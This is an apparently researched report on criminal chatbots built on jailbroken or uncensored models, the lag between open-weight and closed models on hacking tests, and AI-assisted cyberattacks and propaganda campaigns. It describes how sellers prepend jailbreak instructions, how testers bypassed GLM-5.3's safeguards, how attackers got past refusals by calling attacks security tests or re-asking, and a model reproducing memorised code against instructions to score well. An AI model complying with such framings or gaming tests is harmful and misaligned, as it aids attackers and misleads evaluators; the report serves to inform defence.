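Xanthorox wrote clear and effective code for both malicious programming tasks the researchers set. It was much less useful for anything that required current information. Its internet access button produced an error, and it had no information about fairly recent software flaws. The developer also threatened to close the account of anyone who used it for phishing. Sancho and colleagues suggest that an operator who secretly depends on Google has to limit what customers do, or Google will notice. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* judges that a filmed demonstration that helped make Xanthorox's name was an advertising stunt.

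Kriminal is easier to find than most dark-web chatbots because it has an ordinary website that Google indexes. Its sellers say it isn't a jailbreak of someone else's model. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026 by ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, presents evidence to the contrary. Code that the website sends to every visitor's browser lists Kriminal's suppliers, with xAI as the main one for all chats. When asked what it was, the chatbot said Grok 4. The code lists versions of Grok 3, so the evidence is consistent about the company but not the model. Kriminal also offers Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message, but the code doesn't show how it gets access to Claude.

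ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the criminal market. Kriminal advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these figures, but if they are true, the average user has sent about eight messages, while the cheapest paid plan allows about 200 a month. That looks more like people trying a novelty than criminals relying on it for their work.

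*В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (Открытые системы, 2026) describes a study of the leaked service's source code by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200, or roughly 5%, had paid. The service ran an ordinary open-weight Mistral model with instructions to play an unrestricted AI, and it based its answers on publicly available articles about computer security. The advertised automatic network scanning and self-changing viruses didn't exist.

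A leak like this is better evidence than a seller's dashboard, because the operator had no reason to inflate figures that nobody was meant to see. But it covers only one service, and badly made services may be more likely to leak.

The claims about DIG AI are harder to assess. The security company Resecurity noticed it in September 2025 on Tor, the network that most dark-web sites use. Help Net Security's *DIG AI*, which reproduces Resecurity's findings, reports the operator's claim that the chatbot runs on "ChatGPT Turbo". This may mean GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo, two old OpenAI models. According to Cyber Security News, the claim applies to only one of DIG AI's three models. Another makes images with Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and the third is described only as unrestricted.

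Resecurity got DIG AI to write malicious scripts and judged its output good enough for real attacks. Some tasks took three to five minutes, which suggested to Resecurity that the operator had little computing power. Such delays would fit a model running on the operator's own machines better than one rented from OpenAI, though a crowded or badly built website could also cause them. Resecurity says the service has become popular with criminals but gives no user numbers. It also reports that forum mentions and use of malicious AI tools rose more than 200% over 2024 and 2025, but mentions can include advertisements, complaints and jokes.

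Luciferus, a chatbot sold on a hacking forum, may be the clearest sign of where the trade is going, if the security company Sophos, which found it in August 2026, is right about it. The seller claims it is a private model with 120 billion weights. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that Sophos couldn't verify this and suspects, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen. When Sophos asked the cheapest plan for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, it returned source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so they showed that Luciferus agrees to such requests but not that its code works. Its prices also differ between the forum and its website.

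Prices at the bottom of the market have fallen. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes MessiahGPT, drawing on Trellix's research. *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it costs eight dollars a month, a small fraction of what WormGPT charged in 2023. A low price removes one obstacle for beginners, but it may also mean that sellers offer little that people can't get elsewhere.

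### Who can switch them off

When a dark-web chatbot resells access to a closed model, its harmful answers come from a mainstream provider's computers and get past that provider's safeguards. Counting that harm only against "dark-web AI" hides the mainstream provider's failure and an available remedy, since the provider can close the seller's account.

Such sellers depend on the companies whose models they use. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working when OpenAI retired two of its Davinci models on 4 January 2024. OpenAI retired the models because they were old, not because criminals were using them, and providers don't always act on abuse they could see. XXXGPT, for example, kept a demonstration on Poe from July 2023 to March 2024, in open breach of the site's rules.

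ThreatDown thinks Kriminal is resilient because each of its suppliers sees only one part of the business. The payment company doesn't know what was bought, and the company that carries the web traffic doesn't know what the traffic is for. This is less convincing for the model's provider, which receives the requests themselves. Kriminal adds the same block of jailbreak instructions to every request, which ought to be easy to search for. If it were cut off, the seller could reword the instructions, open another account or switch to another supplier listed in its code. Cutting off a reseller is therefore likely to interrupt its business for a while and make it more expensive to run, but not to end it.

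Customers of a reseller also get less privacy than they paid for. The mainstream provider can still log what they type, though under the seller's account rather than their names. The seller can read it too, and might leak it.

A seller who runs an open-weight model on private servers has no such supplier and doesn't depend on a jailbreak that a provider can patch. Markovic says this is why products like Luciferus may last longer than jailbreaks of ChatGPT or Claude. Website hosts and payment companies can still refuse to serve the seller, but the seller can move the same model to another website.

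Some sellers also rent access to open-weight models. Kriminal gets Llama and a Mistral model through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different models, and OpenRouter could close Kriminal's account just as xAI could. Whether a seller can be cut off therefore depends on who runs the model, and open weights allow sellers to run it themselves.

The evidence is too thin to show a trend from closed models to open ones. OpenAI's models dominated in 2023, and Mixtral, Mistral and perhaps Qwen appear among the later products, but the later examples are few, and researchers picked them because they were famous, leaked or easy to inspect. The two best-documented recent cases, Xanthorox and Kriminal, still relied mainly on closed models.

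A better reason to expect a shift is that the gap between commercial models and those criminals can host themselves has narrowed since the release of GLM-5.2 and its successor. Sancho and colleagues thought criminals had little choice but to jailbreak commercial models because self-hosted ones were so much worse. Luciferus could be an early, small example of the private rental services that Saxe predicts.

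### Competition from free and stolen access

Many criminals seem to skip these products. The security company ReliaQuest studied forum discussions and found that people were putting less effort into dedicated criminal models than into jailbreaking mainstream ones or switching to uncensored open-weight models. In a separate search of 16,106 forum listings, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 32 that named particular uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted an application. In the other 12, skilled users explained how to build one at home, for people who didn't want to pay for a commercial product. The search used the names of known models, so it would have missed the many sellers who keep their model secret.

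Legal businesses compete for some of the same demand. In October 2026, during the "Black October" run of software flaws, the start-up Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its unrestricted AI (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*). A person who can download an uncensored model for free, or rent one openly, gains little ability from a forum product that may not work. The seller mostly offers convenience, which matters most to beginners, who are also the easiest to cheat. The branded chatbots therefore seem to add little risk compared with the models they run on.

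Forums also sell access to mainstream models without criminal branding. Rapid7 and ReliaQuest describe a trade in accounts for legitimate AI services, some stolen and others resold at a discount. Rapid7 also found criminals using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to a model. The buyer of a stolen key gets a strong current model, while the victim is billed and the requests appear under the victim's name. The model's refusals remain, so the buyer may still need a jailbreak. But if the provider bans the account, it also cuts off a paying customer, and the buyer can get another key. A stolen business account may also contain source code, legal drafts or customer data that the buyer can read.

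## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A criminal who switches from a jailbroken commercial model to a private one loses some quality, as does anyone who runs an uncensored model at home. How much they lose depends on how good the best open-weight models are. The danger from a model that never refuses is limited by its capability, because a wrong answer helps a criminal no more than a refusal does.

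Researchers usually express the capability gap as the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If an open-weight model released in June does as well as a closed one released in February, the gap is four months. The gap matters only for tasks that the best closed models can do and the best open ones can't yet. Breaking into a company's network with little human help may be one of those tasks, but writing a threatening message isn't.

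### Two tests of hacking

For its July 2026 study, the UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered the most likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking when they came out. The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technical person who knows little about security could do eighteen of them, while eight would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from February, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

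The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model worked alone and made ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking.

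The institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, based on four months for the short tasks and seven for the simulated network. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long job. The earlier figure of six to ten months came from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

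The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability on par with Opus 4.6 and its overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. A network attack that used the full allowance of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

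These costs are based on the prices developers advertise for using models on the developers' own computers, where the developers can see customers' requests. Someone who wants privacy has to pay for a machine instead, and the cost depends largely on how busy they can keep it.

### What a few months are worth

The institute calls the gap preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones. Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

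Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until the maker has written a fix and users have installed it. A factory that updates its control systems once a year gains little from a five-month gap. A fix can also help attackers before it reaches users, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example from October 2026. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users, and GLM-5.3 used them to create working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

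In July 2026, a few days before the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 were due to be released, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model on the same 32-step attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. These results come from a simulated network, and such results exaggerate what would work in practice.

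But the testers had already given the model access to the network. The network had no security software and nobody monitoring it for intruders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The designers had also built in a complete route to the target, which a real network may not have. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gets it inside. This is still a serious ability because many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks.

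Other features of these tests make the models look weaker than they are. The UK institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, whereas a determined attacker would. A small computing budget can also lower a model's score. Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by the length of task a model can handle, in human working time. The Decoder reports that this length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 for GPT-5.3-Codex when the researchers allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million.

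### The release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai planned to spend the time testing the model and strengthening its safety controls, while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. Z.ai presented the model as useful to defenders, saying its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. It acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

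Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, including practice at finding flaws in simulated environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company had not intended the model to improve so much at writing exploits. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of that skill, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Others with enough chips and expertise could train published weights further in the same way, so an open-weight model may become more capable after its release.

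The weights came out around the end of August. Two weeks gave the partners a short head start but left very little time for companies to install fixes and little for outside scrutiny. The four main independent assessments all appeared after the release.

CAISI published the first analysis on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic's analysis followed on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance. GLM-5.3's smaller Flash version built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an automated French summary of The Decoder's report.

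Fasano and colleagues also tried to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but add that it can also help defenders.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an index of general ability, against 63 for Claude Opus 5, and cost $0.68 per task instead of $2.34. A customer who worries about the safety of a Chinese model may decide to pay the difference. The comparison of safeguards may also be uneven, because a hosted model can have filters and monitoring that a downloaded one can't keep. Claude's perfect record in this test doesn't mean that criminals can't misuse it, since the hacker in the OALABS case repeatedly persuaded Opus 4.5 to comply.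 The finding about ability is better supported, because two government institutes with no commercial interest also found a large improvement.

In October the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

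The headline refers to a separate test, in which the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. It could therefore detect what had changed, but this doesn't help find flaws that were there from the start. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers told it not to. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so high scores on such tests may overstate the skill of both open and closed models.

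### A test that nearly gave the wrong answer

In early October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It then ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and published its assessment on 30 October. The model seemed to do even worse than its predecessor, averaging 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80.

The low score was largely due to a problem with the test. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) explains that the model submitted nothing for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34. The institute doesn't know how much each change contributed. It warns that a low score under one set of conditions doesn't show that a model lacks an ability,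 since attackers can freely change the tools and instructions.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A program runs each submitted exploit and records the level of success it reaches. The highest level includes running code of the attacker's choice.

| Model | Weights | Average score out of 16 | Flaws taken to the highest level | Who reports it |
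|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 3.4 | 0 of 41 | 日本時事新聞 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 5.1 | 0 of 41 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 5.2 | 1 of 41 | 日本時事新聞 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 8.3 | 8 of 41 | 日本時事新聞 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 9.9 | 21 of 41 | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 12.5 | Not given | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |

The testers used different conditions. Mythos Preview got occasional human hints, according to The Decoder, although its average was almost as high without them (9.55). CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at about 9.8, but it took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one attempt. The score for Mythos 5 comes from Z.ai's own tests.

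GLM-5.3's average score is close to Mythos Preview's, but it reached the highest level on far fewer flaws, and a partial exploit is of little use to an attacker. Both models also attacked V8 alone, while a real browser has further barriers, including a sandbox that isolates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer. The flaws were already public, so the models may have seen solutions in training. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours and cost $679.

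### Why the estimates differ

Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch puts closed models at that level in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's exploit counts put GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview much closer together. Neither result is clearly wrong, because Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, while Anthropic counted finished exploits from one set of attempts.

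Sudden advances also distort a gap measured in months, because they immediately make every open-weight model look further behind. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking. The UK institute warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict how soon open-weight models would match that advance.

The gap also differs by subject. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across general abilities from January to May 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. GLM-5.2 was ahead in one narrow area of security. Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets one user of a website see another's data. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, compared with 32% to 37% for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

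A gap of a given length means more when progress is fast. If ability doubles at a steady rate, then

best closed ability ÷ best open ability = 2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

Lyptus Research estimated in 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open-weight models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. On those figures, the best open-weight model could handle tasks half as long as the best closed one could, or about an hour and a half when the closed one managed three hours. If the doubling time fell to 2.85 months and the lag stayed the same, the closed model could handle tasks four times as long as the open one could. The difference in what the models can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months holds steady or shrinks.

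An attacker's chances depend on the target's defences as well as the model. If every company had fixed the flaws that last year's closed models could find, an open-weight model at that level would be much less useful for attack. But old flaws tend to stay unfixed for years, and the best open-weight model may already be good enough to exploit them.

### The machines that large models need

The gap describes the best open-weight models, and most people can't run those at home. A model's weights have to fit in memory, and the space they take up is simply

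memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bytes per weight

Compression reduces the bytes per weight, usually with some loss of quality. The figures below exclude the extra memory a model needs for the text it is processing.

| Model | Billions of weights | Memory at one byte each | Memory at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small home model | 8 | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 | 320 GB | 160 GB |
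| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The eight H200 chips that Saxe had in mind hold about 1,128 GB of memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, so it fits at one byte per weight. It uses only 40 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster, but all of them still have to be available. Kimi K3 doesn't fit even at half a byte per weight, based on the size given in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026).

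A gang with money can buy or rent such machines, and so can a seller who spreads the cost over many customers. Someone with only a gaming computer has to wait for smaller models to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of any kind within a year. That estimate concerned general ability, and small models may take longer to catch up on a 32-step attack, because one mistake can make all the later steps fail.

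### Whether removing refusals lowers ability

Removing a model's refusals could also damage its abilities, which would widen the gap for criminals. Hossain and colleagues found that attackers can usually avoid this damage in small models. But they used a general test of ability, which could miss a loss of skill at long hacking jobs, where it would matter most.

Attackers may not need to alter a model's weights to use it for hacking, in which case they keep its full ability. The official version of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attacks, and Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attacks that the British and American institutes set. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused the British institute's short tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again.

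Better refusals might still slow down beginners, but not anyone willing to modify the model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models that NIST's CAISI tested (NIST, 2026).

### Biology

The UK institute warns that a gap measured in hacking doesn't carry over to biology. Developers can improve a model's hacking by letting it attack simulated computers millions of times, because software can check within seconds whether an attack worked. Nobody can check a virus experiment that way. GLM-5.3 is also weaker on facts than on code. It came top on one test of finding software flaws but got 34% on a test of factual knowledge, well below other leading models. It scored 91.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions, which shows considerable scientific knowledge but doesn't test laboratory skills.

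The most reassuring evidence on biology is Wallace and colleagues' test of a retrained gpt-oss, which dates from August 2025. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 had reached the general level of GPT-5.2, a closed model released four months after that test. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence of what a retrained GLM-5.2 could do, and even weaker evidence of what its successor could do.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. This result shows how often the model answers, not how dangerous those answers are. The answers to many sensitive questions are in any textbook, and a model that can reproduce textbook material may still be unable to help a beginner troubleshoot a failed experiment. Measuring the danger the model adds would require comparing beginners who use it with beginners who use a search engine.

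A gap of a few months also helps defenders less in biology than in hacking if, as Amodei warns, vaccines and other defences would take years.

### Where ability hardly matters

Many harmful uses need no more ability than models had years ago. A small model can write abuse, threats or sexual stories about a real person, and it can produce hundreds of versions. The same home computer that can't run GLM-5.3 can run a small model in private. 10a Labs found that uncensored models of that size are already plentiful.

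Neither closing the capability gap nor delaying the next large release by two weeks or six months would change very much for these uses. Fake sexual images come mostly from image models, whose abilities don't depend on how well a language model can hack.

A model's ability matters again when the harm requires sustained effort. An abuser who wants an agent to open accounts, find the victim's friends and adapt to blocking needs a much more capable model than one who wants a single cruel message. A fraudster who wants a chatbot to sustain a false romance for weeks also needs one, because the chatbot's messages have to stay consistent.

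## Which models are used for hacking, fraud and propaganda

Criminals and spies don't always use the most capable model they can get. In the wave of automated hacking that began around September 2026, investigators have mostly found cheap Chinese models, sometimes alongside closed Western ones. The best-documented propaganda campaigns used ChatGPT. OpenAI looks for such campaigns among its users and publishes what it finds, but nobody can do the same for models that people run privately.

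### What providers find on their own services

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned from Claude for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It had banned other accounts too, but chose these because it knew enough about their activity to classify it. It sorted that activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Together, the account holders had used AI for all 14 of the catalogue's broad tactics, from scouting a target to doing the final damage, and for 482 narrower techniques. These figures show what hackers tried with a mainstream model, but don't measure how often they succeeded.

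The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the most important finding is that Anthropic saw evidence consistent with AI letting people with little skill work at the level of far more capable hackers. The inexpert hacker in the OALABS case fits that description.

OpenAI's reports cover propaganda in more detail. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes how the company banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. The users translated and wrote posts for Rybar's own accounts. They also seem to have supplied content to a wider group of accounts on X and Telegram that had no open connection to Rybar. Sometimes they had ChatGPT write a batch of short comments, which then appeared under accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world. OpenAI had the original comments, but a reader who saw only the posted ones couldn't have known which model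 wrote them.

Another Russian campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI announced in August that it had banned the accounts behind this work (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). According to Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026), the operators built a credible-looking institution, gave it a made-up index of national "sovereignty", filled its site with material and used social media to send people there. They didn't use dramatic deepfakes or a large bot network. They also used the names of real researchers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026).

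OpenAI announced further bans on 8 October 2026, which The Record covered in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The social media comments that the Iranian operators wrote with ChatGPT seem to have attracted little attention.

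In both October campaigns, the parts that worked best depended on people, either staff in an office or editors who accepted articles from strangers. Banning the accounts removed a convenient writing tool but left the office and the contacts with editors in place. The operators could replace ChatGPT with a small open-weight model, since even a small model can write a plausible article. The bans probably did more good by exposing the campaigns, because editors and officials then knew whom to distrust.

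There is less evidence on fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use ChatGPT to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. OpenAI also noticed that offenders were increasingly using several models at once, which means a single provider sees only part of the operation. One group, probably Russian, returned after a ban and had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed meant for other models that make video.

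### The tool behind the autumn attacks

Much of the hacking that investigators have described since September involves ARTEX, a program that a Chinese security engineer published on GitHub in August 2026. Companies pay security testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and ARTEX automates that work. Its user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands, run them and react to the results. The agents mostly try known flaws that the target hasn't fixed. When a request fails, they change it within moments or try another password.

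ARTEX has no model of its own. The user connects it to a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, or an open-weight one, such as DeepSeek's or Z.ai's. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the bureau found Chinese models were the most common on copies that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI said attackers used these models because they were capable enough, cost little, and showed no noticeable guardrails when the user presented the attack as a security test.

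In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. In one of the largest known cases, attackers compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers, according to the FBI text reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

The security company CrowdStrike has described two other campaigns. In one, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October and stole personal information on about 67,000 people. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, along with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money.

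The second campaign was espionage. CrowdStrike says a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China, used ARTEX with DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) relays CrowdStrike's claim that the group used a single ARTEX server to attack targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. The group reportedly got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and also broke into an interior ministry in the Middle East. No government or victim had publicly confirmed this when Bot Mutiny published its account on 3 November.

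US officials have since said that hackers tied to China were probably behind recent breaches of systems used by the CIA and the FBI, and that they used ARTEX (New York Times reporting, summarised in Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). It isn't clear how serious the breaches were. ARTEX works with any model, so the officials' statement doesn't establish whether the hackers used an open-weight one.

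The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub in October, but modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition were still circulating in November. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) counted 1,465 machines running copies that anyone could find from the open internet. The FBI later cited more than 1,600. Some of these machines may belong to legitimate testers, and the count misses copies on private networks.

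On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to automated AI attacks in general. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the bureau wants organisations to let software disable stolen passwords and isolate affected machines immediately, then have staff review those decisions.

### The British notice

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached similar conclusions in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a notice published on 24 November 2026. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on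 a provider's computers. The notice doesn't specify how many attackers use open models and how many use resellers.

The NCSC named ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention and listed five others. It said that none of the weaknesses being attacked were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But it called the overall effect "an uplift in capability", because the agents work fast, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run in large numbers. They are also noisy, which for now makes them easy to detect. Good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

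In July, Saxe said that AI had mostly improved attackers' existing tactics, citing an NCSC assessment as part of his evidence. The November notice partly supports him, because attackers are still using old methods. But he also saw no sudden change, and the agency has now reported a sharp rise in attacks. David Chismon, who co-wrote the notice, has separately warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, whereas Saxe expects defenders to gain more.

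ARTEX appeared in August, the weights of GLM-5.3 came out around the end of that month, and attacks rose from September. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show which change caused the rise. Researchers had already told Axios in July that the obstacles keeping criminals from AI, including restricted access and high costs, were starting to fall (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026).

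### Open-weight does not mean private

These attacks are good evidence that hackers use models with published weights, but much weaker evidence that they run them where nobody can see them, because DeepSeek and many hosting companies also sell access to models on their own computers. A hacker who connects ARTEX to one of these services leaves a record there, just as a ChatGPT user does at OpenAI.

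Some of the attackers clearly used hosted models. Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal API keys, which they used to access the models that searched for more keys. A group running a model on its own servers wouldn't need stolen keys to access it. In the same investigation, Amazon found a campaign that fed live deepfakes into the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.

A hosting company can cut off these attackers, just as it can cut off the seller of a dark-web chatbot. The FBI's explanation for DeepSeek Flash's popularity suggests that few of these attackers needed an uncensored copy, because the ordinary version helped when they called the attack a test.

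Clearer signs of private use come from North Korea. The South Korean security company Genians found several indications that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has used and experimented with AI tools, including locally run models. This doesn't show that the local models did anything a hosted one couldn't have. A state-backed group may prefer local models because they keep its plans off a foreign company's computers.

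### Whether anyone has traced an attack to GLM-5.3

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, links GLM-5.3 to attacks on South Korean banks that began in late September, about four weeks after the model's release. Before the report appeared, Lambert had observed that the model had been public for more than a month without anyone publicly attributing a serious attack to it.

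The case doesn't confirm the worst fears about GLM-5.3, though, because the attacker used it to supplement a cheaper model and nobody has shown that the break-ins would have failed without it. Anthropic and others worried about GLM-5.3 mainly because it can write new exploits for well-defended software. ARTEX mostly attacks flaws that are already public, which depends more on patience and low costs than on that skill. DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper to run than Claude Opus in the British tests.

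Lambert was right that releasing one very capable model didn't by itself produce an obvious disaster, but attackers were already using weaker open-weight models. Poireault (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that a Chinese-speaking attacker was using DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia in July, before ARTEX existed. People who watch only the strongest open-weight model for signs of harm are likely to miss most of the harm.

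It is harder to say how much of this harm open weights added. If DeepSeek's models were unavailable, ARTEX users could connect it to Claude or GPT with stolen keys, but they would pay more, meet more refusals and lose access whenever a provider noticed them. Those obstacles would stop some attackers and slow others. They would probably matter least to a state-backed group such as Vapor Panda, which has the money and staff to work around them.

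### Why the records lean towards mainstream services

Providers can search their own logs, but the records of a privately run model stay on the user's machine. Sophos (2026) says that in many incidents, the data that security software collects doesn't show AI assistance either, and that AI is probably involved in more attacks than any security company can prove.

The effect on the published record is simple to write down:

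recorded mainstream cases ÷ recorded private cases = (actual mainstream cases ÷ actual private cases) × (share of mainstream cases traced ÷ share of private cases traced)

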